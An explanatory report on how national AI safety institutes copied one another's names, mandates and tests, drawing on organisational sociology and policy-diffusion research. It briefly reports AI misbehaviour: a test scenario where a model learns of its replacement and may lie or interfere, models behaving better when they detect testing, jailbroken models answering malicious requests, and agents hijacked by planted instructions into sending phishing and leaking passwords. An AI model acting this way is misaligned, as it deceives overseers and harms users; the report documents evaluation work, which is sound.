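# How national AI safety institutes copied one another, and what that did to the testing of frontier models

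## The institutes, their tests and what counts as copying

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models, or that represents its country in that work. Britain and the United States announced the first two at an AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. About a dozen governments now have one, under various official names. The institutes mainly study frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They try to find out whether such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether people could lose control of it. Where possible, they test the model before its developer releases it.

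Many of the later institutes resemble the British one. If they copied its methods, small countries got any good ones for much less than Britain spent developing them, but the institutes now also share any flaws. It is harder than it looks to show that copying took place, and that has to be done before drawing either conclusion.

### The institutes and the Network

The table covers the six bodies that were furthest along in 2024. Most of it comes from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a brief by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG). Several announcement dates come from *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

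| Country or region | Founding | Parent body in 2024 | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023, out of a taskforce dating from April 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None |
| United States | Announced November 2023, leadership named February 2024 | National Institute of Standards and Technology | None |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None |
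| Singapore | 2022 as the Digital Trust Centre, institute role from 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | None |
| European Union | AI Office, 2024 | European Commission | Enforces the EU's AI Act |
| France | Evaluation programme announced May 2024 | Inria (computer science) and LNE (measurement), two research bodies | None |

The EU's AI Office is the only body in the last column that can enforce a law. The others depend on developers' consent, and in Britain that has not changed in three years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe the AI Security Institute as relying on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the missing power to demand access to models among ten gaps in British policy.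 The institute does not seem to be asking for a regulator's role. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it does not wish to mandate requirements for developers.

The institutes differ as much in funding as in law. CFG put initial funding at over £100 million for the British institute and $10 million for the American one for 2024/25. Canada, which is not in the table, had set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years.

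Many of these bodies also belong to a common group, here called the Network. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Members did not need a working institute. When the Network first met, Canada and South Korea had announced plans for one, while Kenya and Australia had joined without any. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement in Seoul but are not among the ten. The Americans announced in September that Kenya would take the last place. China and India are not members either.

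The network's founding statement called for "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes, so some convergence was intended from the start. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

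### The tests

An evaluation is a set of tasks that an evaluator gives a model, with rules for scoring, to measure what the model can do or how it behaves. The cheapest kind is the automated question set. A program sends the model hundreds or thousands of questions, on virology for instance, collects the answers and computes the share that is right. Multiple-choice answers need only be compared with a key. Free-text answers have to be read, and because there can be thousands of them, evaluators often use a judge model, a second language model that grades the first one's output. The whole test fits in a folder of files, so an institute in another country can copy it and run it the same day, along with any mistakes in the answer key.

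In an agentic evaluation, the model uses tools over many steps instead of answering one question. In a typical case, the evaluator sets up an isolated group of computers, gives the model a command line, and asks it to find a secret string of text on a badly protected server. The model issues commands one at a time, receiving the output of each, until it finds the string or reaches its step limit. A script checks the string, and the score is usually the share of attempts that succeed.

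Results in these tests depend heavily on the set-up. A model that fails with fifty steps may succeed with five hundred, or with a better search tool, or with a prompt that tells it to plan first. Evaluators use the word elicitation for changing prompts, tools and settings until the test shows the level of ability they want to measure. A low score after weak elicitation is poor evidence of what the model could do for someone who tried harder. Weak elicitation can also distort comparisons between models. The AI Security Institute reports that two recent open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) perform about as well in cyber tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. That comparison is meaningful only if every model got an equally good chance to show its ability.

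In red-teaming, people try to get past a model's safeguards, sometimes with automated help. They start with a request the model ought to refuse, then rephrase it, wrap it in fiction, translate it, or spread it over a long conversation. This produces a list of attacks that work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and according to CFG, Singapore had also red-teamed a frontier model by 2024. Red-teaming depends so heavily on skill that one institute cannot simply send it to another as a file. When a red team finds nothing, the model may be robust, or the team may not have been skilled enough.

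Human uplift studies measure people. Researchers divide volunteers at random into two groups and give both the same task, say, planning a laboratory procedure. One group may use the model and the internet, the other only the internet. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates:

*uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it*

Uplift is easy to calculate, but it is hard to test enough people to measure it reliably. Suppose 40 people work with the model and 40 without, and 45% of the first group succeed against 30% of the second. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is about 11 points, so chance alone could easily have produced it. Larger groups take more money and time, and a model may be out of date by the time the results are in.

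Another kind of test measures how a model tends to behave when nobody has asked it to misbehave, whereas the others mostly measure what it is able to do. An evaluator might put the model in charge of a fictional company's email, let it come across a message announcing its replacement, and count how often it lies or interferes over many runs. This kind of test is probably the least settled of the five, because small changes in the story can change the result, and a model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

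### How organisations grow alike

Sociologists have a theory of why organisations in fields like this one become so similar, even when all of them are trying to improve. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that the state and the professions had replaced competition as the main cause. They used the term institutional isomorphism for the process by which organisations in a field come to resemble each other through pressure, imitation or shared professional norms.

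Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure from a body on which the organisation depends, such as a government or a funder. The EU's AI Office is a mild example. The European Commission designed it to carry out the AI Act and, according to CFG, gave it the duties of a safety institute as well when the Network was announced. Nobody outside forced this on the EU, and the Office is part of the Commission, but it still took on the role because the Commission told it to. CFG doubts that the job suits it.

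Mimetic isomorphism occurs when an organisation responds to uncertainty about its goal, or how to reach it, by copying one that appears successful. Testing frontier models involves much of this uncertainty, and the spread of institutes after the British summit looks like a case of it. Japan set up its institute within about three months. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that similar bodies have appeared in ten other countries, partly in recognition of the British institute's success and often with British help.

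There is some reason to doubt the part about success. As late as September 2024, CFG could find little public work from any institute beyond the British evaluations, some drafting of codes and a good deal of diplomacy. In February 2024, a Japanese official could have admired only Britain's summit, large budget and very fast hiring. The British team had published a progress report 81 days after its founding and had the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on its advisory board. Those are signs of energy, but they do not show that the tests catch dangerous models.

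The third route, normative isomorphism, works through the professions. People with the same training, who read the same papers and move between the same employers, bring the same idea of good work to every organisation that hires them. This can happen without any government imitating another. The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 alongside NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, and the UK government presented the chance for exchange with academics and companies as an advantage of the timing. A test method that spreads through such exchanges may already be common in the field before any institute adopts it.

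Isomorphism is a possible result of diffusion, the spread of a practice from one organisation to others, but does not cause it. The review chapter *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* criticises many researchers for writing as if it did. Gilardi (2016), a political scientist, similarly distinguishes the growing similarity of government policies, which is an outcome, from the process that diffusion researchers want to understand.

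Organisations can also resemble one another only on the surface. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that many organisations adopt a structure because society regards it as proper, whether or not it helps with the work. Having the expected departments and programmes brings legitimacy and money, which help an organisation survive. But the structure often interferes with the work, so organisations separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They keep the formal structure while the daily work departs from it or hardly happens. To protect the structure, managers keep goals vague and avoid measuring results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. Staff and outsiders assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and they are often right, so decoupling need not involve fraud.

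According to Meyer and Rowan, the temptation is greatest where outsiders find the product hard to judge. Anyone can inspect a car, they point out, but it is difficult to discredit a high-school graduate. CSIS hoped in 2024 that institutes might one day do for AI models what American crash tests did for cars. At present, though, the institutes' work is surely closer to a school's in how hard it is to judge. Crash-test results can be checked against decades of real crashes, but there is no comparable record for checking an institute's report that it found no serious danger in a model.

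An institute could therefore have the title, the director and the seat in the Network and still test almost nothing. It takes time to tell this apart from a slow start. In September 2024 CFG observed that the EU's AI Office, more than 104 days after its launch, still had no chief scientist and no head for its AI safety unit. Those vacancies could reflect decoupling or an ordinary hiring delay in a large bureaucracy. The theory also implies that organisations with the same form may differ a great deal in practice, so a shared name is poor evidence of shared tests.

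### Telling copying from learning and from coincidence

Copying can be justified. A government may look at another's method, check that it works, and adopt it for that reason, which political scientists call learning. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes this from imitation, in which a government copies another because it wants to resemble it, rather than because of the policy's effects. In the paper's examples, a child learns not to touch a hot burner by seeing what happens to someone who does, and imitates an older brother by jumping off the garage roof after him.

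Shipan and Volden tested the distinction between learning and imitation on antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They could not observe officials' reasoning directly, so they inferred it from patterns of adoption. They took it as a sign of learning if a city became more likely to adopt a rule once many others in its state had done so, because there was then more experience to learn from. They took it as a sign of imitation if a city followed its nearest bigger neighbour. They found evidence of learning, imitation, economic competition and coercion by state governments. Imitation faded sooner than the other effects. Larger cities learned more and imitated less.

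Small institutes may also imitate, but that last finding concerns cities, not countries, and the method behind it does not transfer well. The stand-in for learning was reasonable for antismoking rules because health researchers had found that the rules worked and hardly any city repealed them. Shipan and Volden concede that without such evidence it would be hard to say what a later city had learned from an earlier one. There is no such evidence for the institutes' tests. An institute that adopts a test after five others may have learned from them or may have adopted it only because they did, and counting adopters cannot show which.

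A study of companies suggests that imitation is more likely than learning. Haunschild and Miner (1997), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, studied how firms chose an investment bank to advise on 539 acquisitions. Firms sometimes chose a bank that many others had used, sometimes one that a certain kind of firm had used, and sometimes one whose earlier deals had turned out well. The third habit is the closest to learning, and it appeared only where outcomes were highly visible. Uncertainty strengthened the first habit and, in part, the second, but had no effect on the third. Outcomes in AI testing are barely visible, so this report uses "learning" only where there is some record that the copier checked whether the method works.

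All of this assumes that something passed from one institute to another, but two bodies with the same problem can arrive at the same answer separately. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) illustrates this difficulty with the public lists in which states record their own uses of AI. The paper compared which of 23 possible fields each list contained. For each pair of lists, it divided the number of fields in both by the number in at least one, so that 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. The average was 0.53. Some of that overlap may not come from copying, because every list gave the name of the system and the organisation responsible, and it is hard to imagine a useful list that did not.

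Das and Guha then looked for signs of diffusion over time. Lists that appeared within two years of each other scored 0.540 on average and the rest scored 0.504, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.184). The test covered only 120 pairs, so it could have missed a modest effect. Either way, similarity alone cannot establish borrowing. They write that identifying how a design spread requires evidence of relationships between adopters, such as a borrowed template or technical assistance.

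A little probability shows why some likenesses count for much more than others. By Bayes' rule,

*odds of copying after seeing a shared feature = odds before × P(feature | copied) ÷ P(feature | not copied)*

In one invented case, nine institutes in ten would test hacking ability without any outside example. Finding that two institutes both do it then multiplies the odds of copying by at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, which barely changes them. In another invented case, only one institute in a thousand would independently make a particular odd choice, so finding that two made it can multiply the odds by as much as a thousand. The rule can't show who copied whom, and both may have copied a third party, such as an AI company or a university group.

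Four signs can help show whether one institute copied another. Timing is the weakest, but it can rule copying out, because a copier has to come second. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre dates from 2022, before the British institute existed, so whatever else Singapore borrowed, it did not copy the centre from that institute. Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the same summit, so the dates alone do not show who influenced whom.

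Documented contact between two institutes shows that one had an opportunity to copy the other. Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on close collaboration in April 2024, and Britain also formed partnerships with Canada and France. Contact was more useful evidence then than it is now. All members of the Network have been in touch with one another since it began to meet, so contact no longer helps distinguish likely cases of copying from unlikely ones.

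Explicit citation is better evidence of copying. If an institute credits another's method in its manual, or includes another's code in a program under the original licence, there is little doubt that it borrowed, though its reasons may be disputed. It might name a respected partner out of courtesy, or to lend weight to a decision it had already made. Many borrowers don't name a source at all.

The most telling sign of copying is a feature that the copier kept although it serves no local purpose. When two copies of an old manuscript share a strange mistake, scholars infer that one scribe probably worked from the other, or both from the same lost original. The equivalent for an institute might be a test question about British chemical rules in an exam meant for another country, which independent work on the same problem would almost never produce. It can be hard to tell whether a feature has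 a local purpose, because a setting that looks pointless in Nairobi or Seoul may usefully make results comparable with London's.

Nobody seems to have systematically applied the theory of isomorphism to these institutes. The closest work compares them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as perhaps the first model of AI governance that different governments have adopted in a similar form, but notes that they vary a lot. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* catalogues them worldwide. Such comparisons can show how similar the institutes are, but showing that one copied another requires tracing a particular clause, contract or piece of software between them.

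## Mandates in Britain, the United States and Japan

An institute could have copied its mandate, the written statement of its purpose, from another institute. Britain took about half a year to settle its own. In April 2023 the government set up the £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on its COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce. A foundation model is a large AI model, like those behind ChatGPT, that suits many different uses. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go into infrastructure for such models and into buying them for public services. Ministers hoped for economic growth and a "sovereign" British capability, and wanted Britain to set the world's standard for AI safety.

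Over the following months the government gave safety more weight. When it appointed the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth as chair, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke of leadership in "AI safety and development", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In September ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, and on 2 November they turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, and left policy staff in the ministry to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen British AI. So the body that other governments saw in November 2023 no longer had the job of promoting AI.

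### Three founding documents

The British government gave its institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. The institute was to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its early evaluations would cover four areas. The first was dual-use capabilities, such as help with cyber crime or with biological and chemical weapons. The second was societal impacts, including biased output, privacy, manipulation and effects on democracy. The third was the safeguards on AI systems, and the fourth was abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or replicating without help. The institute would not regulate, declare any system safe, or take responsibility for a developer's decision to release a model.

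The American announcement came during the British summit, in the same week as President Biden's executive order on AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) describes a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) intended to evaluate the most advanced models. But the specific tasks it lists are mostly those of a standards agency: developing standards for safety, security and testing and for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments for researchers. NIST (2023) called a consortium of outside organisations a core element of the institute. More than 200 organisations joined, including AI developers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*.

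In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce published a strategic vision for the institute, under which staff would test advanced models before release. This brought the American mandate closer to British practice.

Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced a Japanese institute in December 2023. Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* reported that it might help to develop software for assessing AI risks and act as an accreditation body for AI companies. When the institute opened on 14 February 2024, the economy ministry's release, METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), listed three provisional duties: studying standards for safety evaluation, studying evaluation methods, and working with similar institutes abroad. The list included neither software development nor accreditation.

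By June the institute was describing itself even more modestly. The Japan AI Safety Institute's slide deck *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024) states that "AISI is not an R&D organization." The institute's role in accreditation had shrunk to supporting others as they considered it.

The table compares the three bodies. Most of its figures for money and staff come from *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 paper by Araujo, Fort and Guest.

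| | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Minimise surprise from advances in AI | Lead federal work on AI safety and trust | Support public and private work on AI safety |
| First tasks | Evaluations, safety research, information exchange | Standards, authentication of AI-generated content, test environments | Study of standards and evaluation methods, foreign contacts |
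| Own research | Yes | Yes | No |
| Money | £100 million at first, then yearly funding to 2030 if still needed | $10 million for 2024/25 | Unclear |
| Staff in 2024 | Dozens of researchers | About a dozen | Five teams inside the parent agency |

### Which likenesses came from Britain

Araujo, Fort and Guest called these three bodies the "first wave" and found that all three were technical government bodies with a clear focus on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* credits Britain with heavy influence on all three but expressly leaves aside why such institutes emerged. The four signs of copying (timing, contact, citation and features without a local purpose) support a different conclusion about each similarity.

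The evidence of copying is strongest for the name. Sunak announced the British AI Safety Institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the technology secretary (Donelan, 2023). The Americans used the same name within a week, at Sunak's summit, and Kishida used it in December. Other names were possible, since the EU, France and Singapore gave comparable bodies quite different ones.

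The name "institute" fits Japan's body poorly, because it does no research. Of the features in these mandates, the name comes closest to one kept without a local purpose. It was probably still useful, since a shared name helps foreign officials know whom to call.

The lack of regulatory powers is very weak evidence of copying. NIST had focused on voluntary standards long before 2023, and the Japanese institute's host is an agency that promotes information technology. A new unit inside either agency would most likely have lacked regulatory powers whatever Britain did.

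It is harder to tell whether the focus on advanced models was copied. The two governments were certainly in contact. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Vice President Kamala Harris both attended the summit, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists the United States and Singapore as partners. But the American institute had its own legal origin in Biden's order, and both governments had been talking to the same companies that summer. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from American developers in July 2023, and leading developers had promised the British taskforce priority access to their models. Since both governments were hearing the same warnings from the same firms, they may well have reached the same idea at the same time.

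The governments' references to one another's institutes are limited evidence of copying. American officials wrote that their institute would work with the British one, and METI named both the British and the American institutes as partners for Japan's. Governments usually write about partners this way, and neither METI nor the American officials credited the British mandate as a model. The Japan AI Safety Institute did include the British summit in its account of its background, next to the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of AI principles that Japan had steered through the G7 in 2023.

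The specific borrowing that the Japanese staff recorded was from the Americans. Early on, they translated NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, and produced a "crosswalk" that matches the framework's terms with those of Japan's own guidelines for business. The framework is older than any of the institutes, so Japan was borrowing from NIST as a standards agency and would have had reason to do so even if nobody had founded an institute at NIST.

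Britain probably supplied the name and helped to set the subject, while each institute's host organisation largely determined its work. The American institute inherited its host agency's practice of writing guidelines with industry. The Japanese institute became a coordinator under a council of ten ministries and agencies, with separate teams for strategy, technology, frameworks, standards and security. Its scope extended beyond frontier models to disinformation, bias and data.

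Araujo, Fort and Guest expected Britain and the United States to be "upstream", developing tests, and Japan to be "downstream", using tests that others had developed. Japan said openly that it would not do the research, so its position is not decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense. A downstream institute still needs people who can spot a bad test, and they are largely the same people who could write good tests themselves.

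### The criticisms of 2024

Araujo, Fort and Guest collected three criticisms of the first wave of institutes. One was that they were too narrow, which critics argued for opposing reasons. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that developers could game benchmarks and red-teaming, that these tests covered bias and fairness poorly, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in use. Other critics, mainly American interest groups, thought that the focus on safety would harm innovation and help China. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* recommends that institutes publish their priorities, including what they have postponed and why. That is sensible, but because the first group wanted institutes to consider more kinds of harm and the second wanted them to focus less on harm, it could hardly satisfy both.

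The second criticism was that the institutes were redundant, because standards organisations and the United Nations, which China preferred as a forum, already existed. The institutes also risked duplicating each other, because each mainly ran general evaluations that were not specific to its own country. Araujo, Fort and Guest suggested that countries specialise. Japan might take the governance of computing hardware, given its place in the semiconductor supply chain, and Britain and Canada might take research. They added that duplication can provide an extra line of defence. However, an institute that copies another's test can only catch mistakes in how the first institute ran it.

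The last criticism was that an institute dependent on a developer's goodwill may go easy on that developer, and that voluntary testing may weaken support for binding rules. Araujo, Fort and Guest answered that institutes should be open about their work and leave regulation to other agencies, though they granted that a regulator with its own technical experts might write better rules.

The critics could point to some of the founding arrangements. Britain planned to take staff on secondment from AI companies, and the American consortium included developers. In Japan, the institute's executive director, Akiko Murakami, still held an executive post at the insurer Sompo Japan in December 2024, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2024). This tie seems the least worrying of the three, because an insurer is not a frontier developer.

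### Britain's change to "Security"

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. His department explained in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would get a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said its work "won't change", and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start.

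That seems inconsistent with the 2023 mandate, which listed biased output and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate. The founding document also defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack, and "AI safety" as preventing all harms from AI, accidental or deliberate. By those definitions, checking whether a model can help make a chemical weapon is safety work. In 2025 the government was using "security" in a different sense, closer to national security and policing.

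The published tests give Kyle more support. By May 2024 the institute had reported on whether models could help with cyber-attacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or could act on their own in ways people might find hard to control, and on whether users could get past their safeguards. Bias was not among those questions, so the renaming removed from the mandate a subject that had barely appeared in the institute's main published results.

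However, the institute had invited grant applications on societal harms, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. Critics can also hold a government to its written promises. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that ministers were leaving unaddressed a range of harms they had earlier promised to tackle, and that it was unclear who else would tackle them.

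Kyle (2025) answered this ten days after the renaming, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the ministry was handling bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of reducing discrimination by AI. Funding solutions is different from testing frontier models for bias before or after their release, and Kyle did not offer a team to do that testing in the letter.

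Meyer had also reported that the institute no longer appeared to be looking at AI "running amok". The letter is fairly reassuring on this point. Kyle cited the warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and wrote that Britain could not afford to ignore this. The change in the institute's mission statement does not point to a narrower scope either. The UK AI Safety Institute's *About us* had the old wording about minimising surprise. The UK AI Security Institute's *About us* refers to giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which could cover almost any risk. The institute has since moved from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

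Other critics thought Britain had changed too little, or feared what "security" might come to cover. Ayesha Bhatti, in the Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good uses of AI and spend less effort on narrow risks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at AI Now, a research institute critical of the technology industry, worried about the new ties with the defence ministry's laboratory and warned that superficial checks in the name of security could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. Khlaaf also asked for evaluation insulated from industry partnerships. The press release on the renaming had announced one such partnership, an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using AI in public services. A separate unit of the institute's parent ministry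 made that agreement, but the institute tests Anthropic's models.

Meyer read the episode as Britain aligning itself with President Trump. That week the American vice president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that the subject was now AI opportunity, not AI safety, and Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain may well have responded to American politics, but it can't have copied the American renaming, which came almost four months later. Kyle gave a domestic reason, that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and no published document settles the matter.

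### The American centre and Chinese models

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed inside NIST. In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

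The new task list kept much of the old work. CAISI would help write voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control was not on the list, and the word "demonstrable" is hard to apply to a risk that people mostly expect from future models. Lutnick also gave CAISI jobs that nobody had announced in 2023. It would compare American systems with those of "adversaries", track the adoption of foreign AI, look for hidden malicious behaviour and foreign influence in foreign models, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation abroad.

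Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute's core mission continued under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. A month earlier, Carvao had called Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because Lutnick promised both to enforce national security standards and to free innovators from them.

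CAISI's published evaluations partly settle this. Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and in September 2025 CAISI reported on three from DeepSeek, comparing them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Several of the results, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, come from ordinary safety tests that an institute with the 2023 mandate could also have run. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. In a simulated setting, AI agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords.

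It would have had little reason to run the others. CAISI also reported facts about the market, finding that one American model cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance and that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His interest in the outcome is a reason to want another institute to repeat the jailbreaking tests, though it does not make the figures wrong.

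CAISI also counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones. This test of political bias came a few months after Lutnick complained about censorship and Britain decided not to work on bias. It measured only bias towards the Party, so it would not detect an American model slanting its answers in favour of the United States.

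Later evaluations of Chinese models favored the United States less clearly. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. In 2026 it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2. NIST reported that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models and allowed help with developing cyber exploits, but that it seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI also cautioned that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however strong, and this applies to DeepSeek too. The gap between 94% and 8% may therefore matter less to a determined criminal than how capable the model is. It matters more to a company whose product relies on the model to refuse.

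To compare capability over time, CAISI places models on a scale where 400 points stand for ten times the odds of solving a task:

*odds ratio = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)*

If one model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and should solve about 91% of them. The scale can put models on one trend line even when they were given different tests, but the reliability of each estimate depends on the tests used. CAISI based the cyber score of Kimi K3, the next large Moonshot model, on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and NIST warned that this made the confidence interval wider than for other models.

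The British institute took part in that evaluation, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes as a joint one. The article reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or attacks. The two institutes also set Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that, on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. The later steps take longer and demand more specialist knowledge, so Kimi K3 is probably further behind the American models than the difference in steps suggests. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had directed it and given it network access.

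This joint test fits both new mandates. Kyle had told the British institute to test models "wherever they come from", and Lutnick had told CAISI to test those of adversaries. It would also have fitted the British mandate of 2023, which covered cyber misuse and open-source systems. The two bodies' work on cyber-attacks in 2026 was roughly what Britain had set out to do at the start, with more attention to China. CAISI made a clearer break by also examining cost, market share and party narratives, which were never part of the form that Araujo, Fort and Guest described.

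### The Network's new name and Japan's old one

In December 2025 the Network dropped "Safety" from its name, which now mentions measurement but not what the measurement is for. There is little sign that this changed which risks any member tests for. The Network's first publication of 2026, a list of agreed practices for automated evaluations, dealt with method. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) nevertheless describes American aims in the group in political terms: to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". It also credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, although CAISI did not take that name until seven months later.

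In August 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) still used its original name and described its role much as it had in June 2024, as supporting public and private efforts to promote the safe and secure use of AI. By then, both of the institutes that Japan had named as partners when it launched the institute had dropped "Safety" from their names.

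## China's counterpart and other institutes built from existing bodies

Japan's institute does no research, but it has a director and teams of its own. China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a year later, and it started with no staff or budget. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. It made its public debut in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. The official account of the launch, the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), calls it China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, representing the Chinese side in dealings with institutes elsewhere.

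The fullest history of the coalition is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. This evidence about copying is more direct than what Shipan and Volden had for antismoking rules. It is weaker on motives at the top of the Chinese government, and Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry had backed the project.

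### Eight members, no staff

The members of China's counterpart are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two bodies linked to the industry ministry. One of those two, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), had been testing AI models for some time. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues guess that it is there to coordinate, or to represent industrial development in a group where many people worry about safety.

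CnAISDA is centred on Tsinghua University. Its address and telephone number are there, as are most of its best-known figures: Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership, and Tsinghua has unusually long-standing ties abroad, so it was well suited to host a body that has to deal with both Chinese leaders and foreigners. Fu announced CnAISDA to the English-speaking world in a newspaper article, although CnAISDA's website did not mention her.

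Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions, and that it was not set up to test frontier models. They contrasted it with the British institute, which had £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, which suggests it was meant for a foreign audience. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first and calls the body a "network".

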